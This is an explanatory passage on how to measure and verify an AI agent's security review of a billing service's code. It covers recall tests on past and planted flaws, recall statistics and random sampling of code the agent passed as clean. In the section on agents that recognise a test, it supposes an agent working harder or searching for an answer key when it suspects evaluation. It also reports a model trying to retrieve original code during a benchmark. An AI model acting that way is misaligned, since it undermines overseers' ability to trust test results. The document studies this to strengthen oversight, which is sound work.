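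The agent could read files, list folders and search file names for up to 60 turns. It did not know whether the code contained a known flaw. A separate judge, GPT-5.5, then compared the agent's findings with the description of the flaw and decided whether acting on them would have substantially reduced the problem. The results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets, were:

| Model | Found in 40 pull requests | Found in 49 snapshots |
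|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% (37.5–67.1%) | 61.2% (47.2–73.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% (20.1–48.0%) | 71.4% (57.6–82.2%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% (8.7–32.0%) | 36.7% (24.7–50.7%) |

Newer models have since replaced all three, so these rates are a poor guide to what an agent would find today. The intervals are also wide. After adjusting for the number of comparisons, the researchers could be confident of only one difference, between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on pull requests. They also had a model revise the agent's instructions after studying its misses. GPT-5.5's rate on pull requests rose to 57.5%, but that is only two more flaws found and could easily be chance.

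The judging adds uncertainty because the judge returned "unknown" for seven of Sonnet 4.6's 40 pull requests, and the researchers did not count those as found. If all seven had been correct, Sonnet's detection rate would have been 50% instead of 32.5%. GPT-5.5 also judged its own findings, which may have inflated its detection rate.

The two columns cover different tasks. For a pull request, the agent looked only for flaws that the change introduced, and it had instructions to prefer missing a theoretical problem over raising a false alarm. For a snapshot, it had instructions to audit the code thoroughly and a list of files to start from. An agent that has to choose where to look in a whole repository might find fewer flaws than the second column suggests.

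### Why Airbnb's agents missed flaws

The researchers also read the agents' logs and found that Opus 4.7 stopped after fewer than five tool calls in 68% of its misses on pull requests. On 12 of the 40 pull requests, it made no tool calls and returned an empty report. Most of these 12 were small changes, such as a new feature flag or a one-line change to a parameter, but small changes like these can easily hide an authorization flaw. With the snapshot instructions, no model stopped this early in more than 7% of its misses.

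Sonnet 4.6 explored much more but sometimes assumed that safe-looking code nearby protected a risky method. It would notice the risky method, see an authorization check on a similar one, and stop without confirming that the check covered both. An agent that reasoned this way about the billing service could judge `set_refund_bank` safe because the similar routes have an access check, even though `set_refund_bank` lacks one.

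In three snapshots, GPT-5.5 opened the file that contained a well-known dangerous call and reported nothing. The call loaded YAML data in a way that could let an attacker run code on the server. Sonnet 4.6 reliably found the same mistake.

These misses need different remedies. An instruction to open the surrounding files might help with the early stops, but it wouldn't help GPT-5.5, which had already opened the right file. To catch what GPT-5.5 missed, the reviewer could use another model or a simple rule that flags every use of the dangerous call. The reviewer couldn't choose between these remedies from a recall figure alone.

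All three models consistently missed some kinds of flaw:

- mistakes in business logic and ways to exhaust the service's resources
- known vulnerabilities in dependencies
- responses containing fields that only staff should see
- attacks in which data passes through several services before it does harm

In the snapshots where Sonnet 4.6 missed the known flaw, it still reported an average of five other problems. Many could be real, but the test could not show whether they were, because it measured recall only on flaws Airbnb already knew about.

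### Planting flaws in a copy

Past flaws are realistic, but a project may have too few of them. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri propose writing deliberately insecure pull requests against real repositories and never merging them. The reviewer of the billing service can do something similar at the commit that the agent originally reviewed:

1. Choose the kinds of flaw and their places. Take the kinds from the grid of weakness classes and from the project's past flaws, and include some that span several files. Put each flaw in a different file, because the older models that Pushkar and colleagues tested found a smaller share of flaws when one file contained many. Choose the places without looking at which files the agent read.

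2. Write each flaw as a developer might make the mistake. Undoing an old fix is a cheap way to get a realistic one. The program should still run and pass its tests, and no comment or odd variable name should give the flaw away.

3. Validate each flaw. An attack should succeed on the planted copy and fail on the original. List the files that someone needs to see to identify the flaw, then give only those files to a person or a model and check that they can find it. Take away one file at a time to confirm that each is necessary.

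4. Hide the list. Keep it outside the repository, delete the copy's version history and cut off network access. Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, specifies that testers should not know about the planted faults. The agent should likewise get its ordinary brief.

5. Score the report. A finding counts only if it explains how an attacker triggers the flaw and which safeguard fails.

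6. Remove every planted flaw. Delete the copy, take the planted flaws out of the list of findings that goes to developers, and search the real repository to make sure that none has entered it. The copy should never contain real customer data or connect to live systems.

The person or model that plants the flaws should not be the one under test, because a model might plant only the kinds of mistake it can recognise. *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (2019) describes a similar problem with a planting tool called EvilCoder. Its flaws inherit the limits of the static analysers it uses, which can bias a test of other analysers.

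Here is a function from the billing service that is safe as written:

```python
def download_receipt(user, receipt_id):
    receipt = find_receipt(receipt_id)
    require_access(user, receipt.account)
    return receipt.file
```

To plant a flaw, the reviewer changes the third line to `require_access(user, user.account)`. The function now checks whether customers may use their own account, which is always true, so it returns anyone's receipt. To validate the flaw, the reviewer logs in as one test customer and requests another's receipt. The copy with the flaw returns the receipt, while the original denies the request.

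The agent has found the planted flaw in `download_receipt` if it reports that the access check uses the wrong account. If it reports only that the function has no limit on the number of requests, it has named the right function but missed the planted flaw.

### Recall from 20 planted flaws

Suppose the reviewer plants 20 flaws and the agent reports 14 of them. Its recall on the planted flaws is

14 / 20 = 70%

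With only 20 flaws, luck makes a large difference. The *Wilson interval* is a standard way to show how large:

limits = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the recall in the test (0.7), n is the number of planted flaws (20), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 48% to 85%. If the reviewer repeated the test with many fresh sets of 20 similar flaws, about 95% of the intervals would contain the agent's true recall on such flaws.

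Planting more flaws narrows the interval, but slowly:

| Planted | Found | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 70% | 40–89% |
| 20 | 14 | 70% | 48–85% |
| 50 | 35 | 70% | 56–81% |
| 100 | 70 | 70% | 60–78% |

A perfect score can mislead too. QATestLab's *Estimation of Number of Errors. Mills Model. Part II* describes the extreme case, in which a tester plants one error, finds it, and concludes that no real errors remain. The Wilson interval for a detection rate of one out of one runs from 21% to 100%.

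The same calculation helps in assessing vendors' claims. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reports that its review system found all 21 flaws planted in an unpublished driver, with no false alarms. It also found 96% of 28 past flaws in one Windows component and all 7 in another. The intervals for these three detection rates are 85–100%, 82–99% and 65–100%. These are strong results, but the last is consistent with the system missing a third of such flaws.

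### Mills's estimate of the total

In the same run on the planted copy, suppose the agent also reports 12 real flaws. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, those 12 are about 70% of the total:

estimated total = real flaws found × planted flaws / planted flaws found

12 × 20 / 14 ≈ 17

Testers call this Mills's estimate, after Harlan Mills, who described the method at IBM in 1972. It suggests that the agent missed about five real flaws. Dividing 12 by the two limits on recall gives a range of about 14 to 25 real flaws in total. This range is a little too narrow because it ignores the luck in finding 12 real flaws rather than 11 or 13. The reviewer can rule out any total below 16, since the two earlier runs had already confirmed 16 real flaws.

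The capture-recapture estimate of about 20 falls within the range. The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) warns against putting much confidence in any one estimate of this kind and suggests that several estimates from different methods are probably the best anyone can get. Unlike repeated runs, planted flaws can expose a kind of flaw that every run misses, but only if someone thought to plant that kind.

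The 70% also depends on the mix of planted flaws. Suppose the results were:

| Planted flaws | Planted | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible within one function | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Spread over several files | 10 | 5 | 50% |

If 6 of the 12 real flaws are of each kind, the reviewer can estimate the kinds separately:

6 / 0.9 + 6 / 0.5 ≈ 19

Most of the estimated misses are now flaws that span several files, so the reviewer knows where to look next. But both recall figures are very uncertain because each is based on only ten flaws.

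### Whether planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones

*Fault-Based Testing* illustrates the problem with an analogy to counting fish. Biologists who tag chub can estimate how many chub a lake holds, but they can't use the same tags to estimate the number of trout unless trout are as easy to catch. Similarly, planted flaws can't be used to estimate the number of real flaws unless the real ones are as easy to find.

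There is clear evidence of such a difference for *fuzzers*, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to look for crashes. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers for more than 80 years of processor time in total. In tcpdump, a program that analyses network traffic, the fuzzers found 59 of 76 planted bugs but none of the 28 known real ones. They found none of the 50 real bugs available across all the programs.

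One likely reason is that the planting tools put bugs close to code that runs in ordinary use. Placing bugs farther away can make it harder to confirm that they can be triggered. In an image decoder, the planting tool placed 97 bugs at the edge of the code that earlier inputs had reached, and the fuzzers found only one. But the tool had no input that triggered those bugs, and some may have been impossible to trigger. This is a good reason to require a working attack for every planted flaw.

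An older experiment found less of a difference between planted and real errors. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes 17 Pascal programs written independently for the same job. The researchers made 408 versions, each with one planted error, and measured how long each ran before it failed. Planted and real errors were about equally hard to find overall, but some errors were much harder to find than others of the same type. Occasionally a planted error corrected a real one. The billing service's reviewer should therefore rerun the attacks for the known real flaws on the planted copy to check that they still work.

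Agents read code, so neither experiment shows how much easier planted flaws are for them to find. Planted flaws may be easier if the planter just deletes one check, because AI models are good at detecting when a function lacks a check that its neighbours have. Real flaws are often spread across more code. Yang and colleagues found that recall averaged 69.6% when only one file was needed to explain a flaw, and 38.5% when five or more were needed. Recall was also lower for logic errors (51.5%) than for memory errors (73.1%). A reviewer who plants 20 simple mistakes, each in a single function, will probably underestimate the agent's miss rate.

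### Flaws that someone has already found

Testing with past flaws avoids the problem of artificial mistakes, but it includes only flaws that somebody found, and those that nobody has found may be harder to find. At Airbnb, authorization flaws were so common in the records that the researchers sampled them separately. Their frequency reflected where people had looked as well as what was in the code.

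In the test on ordinary bugs by Yang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft, the best agent found a smaller share of the bugs that had slipped past human review than of those that reviewers had caught. Bugs that are easy for people seem easier for agents too. If that also holds for bugs that people have never discovered, agents will find an even smaller share of those.

In the test on 265 vulnerabilities, all eight models missed the same 23. If their misses had been independent, the expected number missed by all eight would have been less than one. Anthropic's security-review tool, running one of the eight models, later found six of the 23, so a more exhaustive search can find at least some of them.

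The code has also changed, since developers have fixed the billing service's 15 past flaws. Whatever exposed those 15 did not expose the flaws that remain. Microsoft's system found 96% of the past flaws in one component, but Microsoft similarly warns that this does not mean it will find the same share of future ones. The reviewer should treat recall on past flaws as an estimate that is more likely to be too high than too low for the current billing service.

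### Flaws the model may have seen before

A model's training data may include the public description of a past flaw or the code that fixed it. The agent could then report the flaw from memory instead of finding it in the code, a problem researchers call *contamination*.

To look for contamination, Yang and colleagues compared each model's recall on vulnerabilities that developers fixed before its training data ended with its recall on those fixed afterward. For Claude Sonnet 5, recall was 9.6 percentage points lower on the later ones, with a 95% interval from 22 points lower to 2.4 points higher. Three other models also did worse on the later flaws and one did slightly better, but chance could explain any of the five differences. Contamination could therefore have inflated these scores a lot or not at all.

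Two other tests give partial answers. *Revelio* (2026) describes a tool that found 69% of the known flaws in a public collection. With web search turned off, it also found more very recent vulnerabilities than the competing agents did. In the Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft test, agents' scores fell by up to 25.5% on private code that was certainly not in their training data. But the private bugs were also harder, with only 22.8% visible in the change itself, compared with 46.1% of the public ones. This difference explained about a fifth of the gap in scores.

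An agent doesn't need to remember a fix if it can look it up. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) gave agents programming tasks from public projects and found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the original code in half of its attempts. The retrievals failed only because the researchers had disabled network access. 64% of GLM 5.3's reasoning records contained a claim to recall the original code, though the researchers could not easily check whether the recalled code was right.

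Planting new flaws in public code only partly solves the problem, because a model that knows the original can look for differences. In *AttackonCTF* (2026), four AI detectors found 75% to 83% of the flaws planted in hardware designs when they had reference information. Microsoft's unpublished driver was a better choice for this reason.

The billing service is private, so the model probably hasn't seen its code in training. Clues to the flaws are more likely to come from the repository itself. If the reviewer restores an old flaw by undoing its fix, the change log may still describe the fix, and a test may still include the fix's ticket number. The reviewer should remove such clues from the copy before the agent sees it.

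### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may also work harder if it suspects someone is testing it. No published experiment appears to have measured how often agents recognise planted security flaws as a test, or how much their recall changes when they do.

The reviewer can at least check the log for signs that the agent suspected a test. The agent might write that a flaw looks deliberate, or search for an answer key. Its effort might also change. In its original review of the billing service, the agent read 2,100 functions in full. If it reads 2,900 in the copy with planted flaws, given the same brief, the 70% recall measured on that copy probably overstates the recall of the original review. Effort also varies between ordinary runs, so the reviewer should compare several of them with several planted runs before attributing the difference to the test.

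## Sampling the code that the agent passed as clean

Tests on known flaws measure how an agent performs on an old version or an altered copy of the code. To check the clean verdicts in the report itself, the reviewer can pick functions at random from those the agent passed and have a person read them. The selection has to be random because a reviewer who chooses by eye will tend to pick suspicious-looking functions, which reveal little about the others.

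For the billing service, the draw should cover all 2,988 functions that the agent's original report implicitly passed, including those that the agent never read and those where it suspected a flaw and then dropped it. A short script is enough:

```python
import random

sample = random.Random(seed).sample(sorted(clean), 100)
```

Here `clean` contains the identifiers of the 2,988 functions, and `seed` is a number that fixes the random choice, so anyone can repeat the draw. The reviewer should choose the sample size in advance but make the draw only after the agent has finished, so the agent can't know which functions a person will read.

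### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers have used this kind of check for years. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a large company may have millions to search. Its lawyers use keywords, or software that learns from their decisions, to pick out documents that are likely to be relevant, and set the rest aside. *Elusion* is the share of the set-aside documents that are relevant. An *elusion test* estimates this share from a random sample of those documents.

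Lawyers have good reason to check for missed documents. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (2026), a practice guide, describes a 1985 experiment in which experienced lawyers believed they were finding at least 75% of the relevant documents but were finding only about 20%.

In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc* (2018), the plaintiffs wanted a random sample of everything that a drug maker's keyword search had not matched, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois agreed. The company had proposed to discuss further searches only if the plaintiffs had reason to think that documents were missing. The court noted that the company complained of the cost but gave no evidence of it. Under the plaintiffs' terms, the company would hand over any relevant documents in the sample, and the two sides would then discuss changes to the keywords.

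The sample had to give a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence, which takes 2,399 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) says this number became an "odd fixation" in the field. In the billing service, 2,399 functions would be 80% of those the agent passed as clean.

### Why lawyers criticise the elusion test

Recall can be poor even when the elusion rate is low, because the two have different denominators. In an example from the practice guide, a review finds 55,000 relevant documents and sets aside 900,000 others, of which 5% are relevant. That 5% comes to 45,000 documents, so recall is only 55%.

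A more serious criticism is that many elusion tests sample only the documents that nobody read, and leave out those that a person read and wrongly rejected. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by a consultant who has advised plaintiffs' lawyers, illustrates this with an invented review of five million documents:

| | Accepted as relevant | Read and rejected | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
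| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Relevant ones, estimated from samples | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

If the lawyers sampled only the unread documents, they would estimate recall as 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. Sampling all three groups lowers the estimate to 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%.

The same thing happened in a real comparison in 2026. The law firm Redgrave had a 24-person team review about 45,000 documents with software that learned from the team's decisions (Keeling, *Results Are In*). The team's elusion test found no relevant documents, which implied 100% recall, but a random sample of the whole collection put recall at 64% (Neil Cameron, *Gen AI TAR*). The elusion test could not detect relevant documents that the team had read and rejected.

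`charge_batch` is the equivalent in the billing service, because the agent read it and wrongly passed it. A reviewer who sampled only functions that the agent hadn't read would miss it.

Some courts now require the broader sample. Gilbert (2018), an order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig*, set the pattern for reviews that use such software. The sample contains 500 documents that the review accepted, 500 that people rejected and 2,000 that the software excluded. An expert reads all 3,000 mixed together, without knowing which group a document came from or what anyone decided about it. The order treats recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but the importance of the missed documents also matters. In 2025 a New Jersey court ordered the same method in a case about insulin prices, according to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation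 Resolved by Court* (2025). In *Joint Status Report* (2026), a July court filing, the parties to another case were still asking a judge to settle how they should validate their reviews.

### What a sample with no flaws can rule out

Suppose a person reads 100 of the billing service's 2,988 clean functions and finds no flaw. If a share p of the pool is flawed, the chance of drawing n sound functions in a row is about (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

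(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 100, this gives 2.95%, or 88 functions. If more than 88 were flawed, a sample with no flaws would have been quite unlikely, but any smaller number remains plausible.

The *rule of three* approximates the same bound as 3/n, which is 3% for 100 functions. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p.

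The exact formula assumes an infinite pool. Correcting for the pool's actual size lowers the bound only from 88 to 86 here, but the correction is larger when the sample is a large part of the pool.

Even with a bound of 3%, the agent's recall may be low. If the agent found 12 flaws and missed 88, its recall was 12 / 100, or 12%. The sample alone can't rule out recall that low.

### Allowing for the person's own misses

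The calculation so far assumes that the person notices every flaw in the functions they read. If they notice only a share d, a flaw comes to light only when the function is flawed and the person spots it, which has probability p × d. The bound becomes

p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / d

People noticed about half of the planted problems in some of the experiments on code review. With d = 0.5, the bound for 100 functions doubles to about 6%, or 176 functions:

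| Functions read, no flaw found | Bound if the person notices every flaw | Bound if the person notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% (284 functions) | 19.0% (568) |
| 100 | 3.0% (88) | 5.9% (176) |
| 300 | 1.0% (30) | 2.0% (59) |
| 1,000 | 0.3% (9) | 0.6% (18) |

The reviewer can get a rough value of d by mixing the 12 functions with confirmed findings into the sample and giving it to a reader who hasn't seen the report. If the reader notices 6 of the 12 flaws, d is about 50%, though with so few flaws the 95% interval runs from 25% to 75%. If d were 25%, the bound would be nearly 12%, or about 350 functions. Even that may be too low, because the flaws the agent found are probably easier to notice than those it missed.

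Mixing in these functions also keeps the reader from assuming that everything in the pile is clean. ACEDS lists that assumption as a possible cause of misleading results in legal reviews. For the same reason, the reader should not see the agent's verdicts or reasons during the first reading.

The practice guide recommends a second pass in which the reader sees the original decisions, reconsiders any disagreement, and logs every change. This can correct the reader's own mistakes. In Redgrave's comparison, the expert first marked 73 of 1,000 sampled documents as relevant without seeing the AI's decisions. After reading the AI's reasons for 151 documents on which they disagreed, the expert marked ten more as relevant. By that count, the expert had missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%.

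Cameron objects that nobody checked whether the AI's reasons were correct or merely persuasive. A code reviewer can settle many disagreements by testing the code rather than judging the agent's reasons. If the reader reports a flaw and the agent claims that a check prevents it, the reviewer can run the attack.

### Careless reviews and rare flaws

The next table shows what a sample of 100 functions is likely to reveal if the person notices half of the flaws they read:

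| Flawed functions among the 2,988 | Chance that the sample includes one or more | Chance that the person notices one or more |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Over 99.9% | 99% |
| 60 | 87% | 64% |
| 12 | 34% | 18% |
| 1 | 3.3% | 1.7% |

The person checking the sample will almost certainly find a flaw if the agent left one in every ten functions, but will probably find nothing if the agent missed 12 flaws in total. Missing those 12 would still mean the agent's recall was only 50%.

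The sample is nearly useless for ruling out a single severe flaw. To bring the bound down to one in a thousand, the person would have to read about 3,000 functions and find them all sound, but the pool has only 2,988. With the correction for a limited pool, 1,887 sound functions would be enough to rule out three or more flawed ones at 95% confidence. To rule out even one, the person would have to read 2,839 functions, or 95% of the pool, without missing a flaw. A person who notices half of the flaws couldn't reach that confidence even by reading the entire pool, because they would miss a lone flaw half the time.

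### Sampling more heavily where the risk is higher

A simple random sample doesn't account for risk, so most of the 100 functions will be ordinary helper code. In *stratified sampling*, the reviewer divides the pool into groups and draws separately from each. According to the practice guide, most document reviews don't need this, and it should be reserved for collections whose parts are likely to differ. Parts of a program differ a great deal, since a mistake in a function that formats dates rarely matters as much as one in a function that moves money.

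One way to divide the sample is to give each group a weight for how likely and how harmful a missed flaw would be:

group's share of the sample = (functions × weight) / (sum of functions × weight over all groups)

Suppose 8 of the agent's 12 findings were in functions that handle an entry point, which leaves 112 clean ones. The reviewer chooses these weights before making the draw:

| Group | Clean functions | Weight | Functions × weight | Sample |
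|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle an entry point | 112 | 20 | 2,240 | 32 |
| Check access, or handle money, passwords or personal data | 376 | 6 | 2,256 | 32 |
| Other functions | 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 | 36 |
| Total | 2,988 | | 6,996 | 100 |

The weights are a judgement, but their effect is easy to calculate. If the person finds no flaw, and again assuming that they notice every flaw they read, the bounds for each group are:

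| Group | Sample in proportion to size | Flawed functions it can't rule out | Sample by risk | Flawed functions it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle an entry point | 4 | 59 | 32 | 10 |
| Access, money, passwords, personal data | 13 | 77 | 32 | 34 |
| Other functions | 83 | 89 | 36 | 200 |

The reviewer learns much more about the code an attacker can reach and less about the rest. The bound for the whole service gets worse, from 88 functions to about 200, because all the missed flaws could be in the group the reviewer sampled most thinly. A reviewer who uses a weighted sample should report a bound for each group instead of putting the total of 100 into a formula that assumes a uniform draw.

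### Functions, entry points and paths

Single functions are easy to list and quick to read, but some flaws can't be seen by reading one function alone. The company name that can run as a spreadsheet formula, for example, involves both a web route and a nightly job. The chance that a sample of 100 includes both functions is about one in 900, and even then the person would have to realise they are connected.

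The reviewer can draw larger units instead:

| Unit | What the person reads | What the person may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Function | One function, with a quick look at what it calls | Flaws that span several functions |
| Entry point | The handling function and everything its data reaches | Flaws that need two requests at once |
| Path | One route from where data enters to where a program uses it | Anything on a path that isn't on the list |

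Sampling paths would be the best way to find the spreadsheet flaw, but a random sample needs a complete list, and nobody has a complete list of paths if the call graph has gaps. It is more practical to sample entry points and follow the data from each one, including through the database to any other program that reads it. If a reviewer reads 30 of the 112 clean entry points this way and finds no flaw, the upper bound on the share with a flaw is 9.5%, or about 11 entry points. That is looser than the bound for 100 functions, but it covers flaws that a sample of functions would almost never reveal.

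The bound applies only to the kind of unit sampled. A result about entry points can't be restated as a percentage of functions, because one entry point may lead to dozens of functions and several entry points may lead to the same function.

### When the sample turns up a flaw

Suppose the weighted sample includes `charge_batch`, and the human reviewer notices that it checks access only for the first row. They confirm the flaw by charging another test customer's account, and then do three things.

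1. **Find the cause.** If the log showed that the agent never received the function, the reviewer would look for other unread code. Here the agent did receive it, so the cause is a misreading.

2. **Search for siblings**, meaning other functions with the same mistake. The command `git grep -n "require_access(.*\[0\]"` lists lines that check only the first item of a list. Some siblings will look different, so a script should also list every function that calls `require_access` outside a loop and then acts on several accounts inside one. A person reads all the matches.

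3. **Widen the sample in the same group.** One flaw in 32 functions suggests about 376 / 32, or 12, flawed functions in the group, and the 95% upper bound is about 53. If the reviewer draws another 60 functions from the group and the person finds nothing, the estimate falls to 376 / 92, or about 4.

Siblings that the reviewer finds by searching should go into the report but not into this estimate. They weren't drawn at random, so counting them would make the group look worse than it is.

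When the passed code is sampled more than once, the first sample has to stay in the calculation. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, criticise a common practice in which lawyers sample documents, resume the review if any are relevant, and repeat until a sample contains none. This makes the process more likely to stop on a lucky sample that makes the review look better than it is.

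If 3% of the clean functions are flawed, a sample of 100 will contain no flaws about 5% of the time. A reviewer who draws five samples without improving the review has a 22% chance of getting at least one sample with no flaws. A fresh test is reasonable once the agent has corrected the cause of the failure and reviewed the code again, but the reviewer should record how many earlier samples failed.

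## Dividing the reviewer's time and deciding whether to accept

The billing service averages 12 lines per function, so a sample of 100 functions comes to about 1,200 lines, or six hours of careful reading. A reviewer with one day for the whole job can't read all of that and also finish the rest, so they have to decide what to read, what to leave to software, and which gaps to accept.

### How fast a person can read code carefully

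The six-hour figure is based on a review pace of 200 lines an hour. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of programs whose developers had reviewed their own work. Reviews at 200 lines an hour or slower caught more than half of the defects in the code.

AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* gives looser limits, based on 2,500 reviews at Cisco. It recommends reviewing 300 to 500 lines an hour, in sessions of at most 200 to 400 lines and 60 to 90 minutes. The article comes from the company that sold Cisco its review tool. The time limit partly follows from the other two, since reading 400 lines at 400 lines an hour takes an hour.

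NASA's records cast some doubt on both limits. *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters* (Shull and Seaman, 2008) compared team inspections of code, designs and other documents. Before 1995, slower inspections found more defects than the others (an average of 15.6 against 7.4), but later inspections showed no clear difference (4.4 against 4.1). The 36 meetings that ran over two hours found more defects than shorter ones, though fewer per hour of effort.

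A break every hour or so is therefore an unproven precaution, but it takes little time. Reading speed affects the plan more. At 200 lines an hour, a person can read 1,600 of the billing service's 36,000 lines in eight hours, or 4.4%.

### The order of work

1. Software compares the scope list with the log and the report, and lists the blank cells in the grid of entry points and weakness classes.
2. The person examines the riskiest gaps.
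3. The person reads a few critical entry points, still without opening the report.
4. The person opens the report and reads the findings.

The gaps come early because people tend to give less time to whatever they reach last. The findings come last because they draw people's attention towards what the agent noticed, and because they need the least checking by hand, as a script can rerun most proofs of concept.

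The software should show the person only what doesn't match. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in which reviewers saw AI-written patches that responded to their comments. They spent 5.5% longer looking at each change, because they felt responsible for checking the patches too. Meta then collapsed the patches, so reviewers saw them only if they chose to, and the increase disappeared. A reviewer of the billing service similarly doesn't need to see 100 matching entry points above the 20 missing ones.

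False gaps do more harm than just cluttering the list. A developer interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) described getting so many false positives that people start ignoring the feedback and miss the real issues. If the first ten gaps turn out to be routes the agent wrote in a different format, the reviewer should fix the script before reading further.

### Looking at the code before the report

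Most of the evidence for looking first comes from other tasks. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it left the main ingredient off its list of what was on the plate and suggested replacing something else.

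Some participants saw the advice immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first. They had to decide before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to request it. When the AI was wrong, the results were:

| | Followed the AI's mistake | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the advice immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Used one of the three designs | 48% | 27% |
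| Had no AI | n/a | 49% |

The designs helped, but people with no AI still did much better on these questions. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is best. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, the designs barely changed accuracy, and participants found them more complex to use.

A study of specialists is less encouraging about omissions. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-ray images with an AI that flagged possible problems. Eleven saw the flags immediately, and eight saw them after making a provisional diagnosis.

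| | Saw the flags immediately | Decided first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a problem that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Reported a problem that the AI had not flagged | 7% | 8% |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 90% |

Deciding before they saw the AI's flags made the radiologists less likely to go along with them, but it had no detectable effect on how often they reported something the AI hadn't flagged. It may also have led them to dismiss correct flags, since those who decided first changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the flags, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. A code reviewer who has already judged a function safe might likewise dismiss a correct finding, so reviewers should rerun a finding's proof of concept before rejecting it.

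Tufano and colleagues found that people who review code alone at least look in more places, but nobody in their experiment looked at the code first and then read the AI's review.

Notes written by the code's author may do less harm. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author annotated the code for the reviewers, who then found very few defects. The tool's vendor examined 300 of these reviews and concluded that the authors had found and fixed their own mistakes while writing the notes, not that the reviewers had only checked the code against the notes. An agent's reasons for calling code clean don't have this benefit, because the agent isn't correcting the code as it writes them.

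All this supports a short look at the code before reading the agent's report. For each critical entry point, the reviewer writes down who should be able to use it and which line of code stops everyone else, then compares these notes with the report. This takes an hour for a handful of entry points, and the agent's account can't influence the notes because the reviewer writes them first.

### Instructions and checklists for people

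People find far more security flaws when asked to look for them. In *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), 150 participants, most of them experienced developers, reviewed a 160-line change that contained two flaws. The change wrote users' passwords to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

| Instructions | People | Found the logged passwords | Found the use of MD5 |
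|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security flaws | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Look for security flaws, using a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Look for security flaws, using a checklist of 7 relevant items | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

For both flaws together, the detection rate rose from 12% to 54%, a factor of about four and a half. The eightfold improvement that Braz and colleagues describe is a ratio of odds.

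The checklists had no measurable benefit, even though both included items pointing to the two flaws. Many participants who missed the use of MD5 said they lacked the knowledge to recognise it. An item about weak methods doesn't help someone who thinks MD5 is secure. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit from checklists.

A person checking an agent's security review already knows to look for security flaws, so the instruction matters most for colleagues who read a sample. They should get explicit instructions to look for security flaws, not just a request to "take a look". The grid is still a useful record of what the agent considered, but giving it to a person probably won't help them notice more.

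Completing a checklist can even make a review worse. In a preliminary test, Liu and Gao gave a model 30 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and a repaired one. The model judged 10 pairs correctly with no help. When it had to work through a checklist of facts from a static analyser, it judged only 5 or 6 pairs correctly and called more functions safe.

### A second reviewer

Some of the best evidence on adding a second reviewer comes from *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997). They randomly varied the number of reviewers in 88 inspections of new C++ code on a real project at Lucent Technologies. Two reviewers found more defects than one, but four did no better than two. Two people working separately did about as well as two working together, so a second reviewer can work independently without any obvious loss.

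Reviewers often found completely different defects. The median inspection took about 22 person-hours per 1,000 lines, including preparation and meetings. The experiment is old and covered defects in general, but it supports the fairly low-effort rule that two people should read the riskiest code separately, without adding a third and fourth.

### A pull request and a whole repository

A person can read all the code in a small pull request. At 200 lines an hour, a 60-line change takes about 18 minutes. The reviewer reads it with security in mind, follows any risky call into the surrounding code, and only then opens the agent's comments. There is no need to sample, and the scope list contains only the change and whatever it affects. Working out what the change affects needs care, because a one-line change to a feature flag can expose a route that nobody has reviewed.

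Even 18 minutes may be too long to spend on every change. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, argue that AI coding tools produce code faster than people can review it. A team could save this kind of reading for changes to access checks, payments, personal data and entry points, and leave the rest to automated checks and regular audits of the whole repository.

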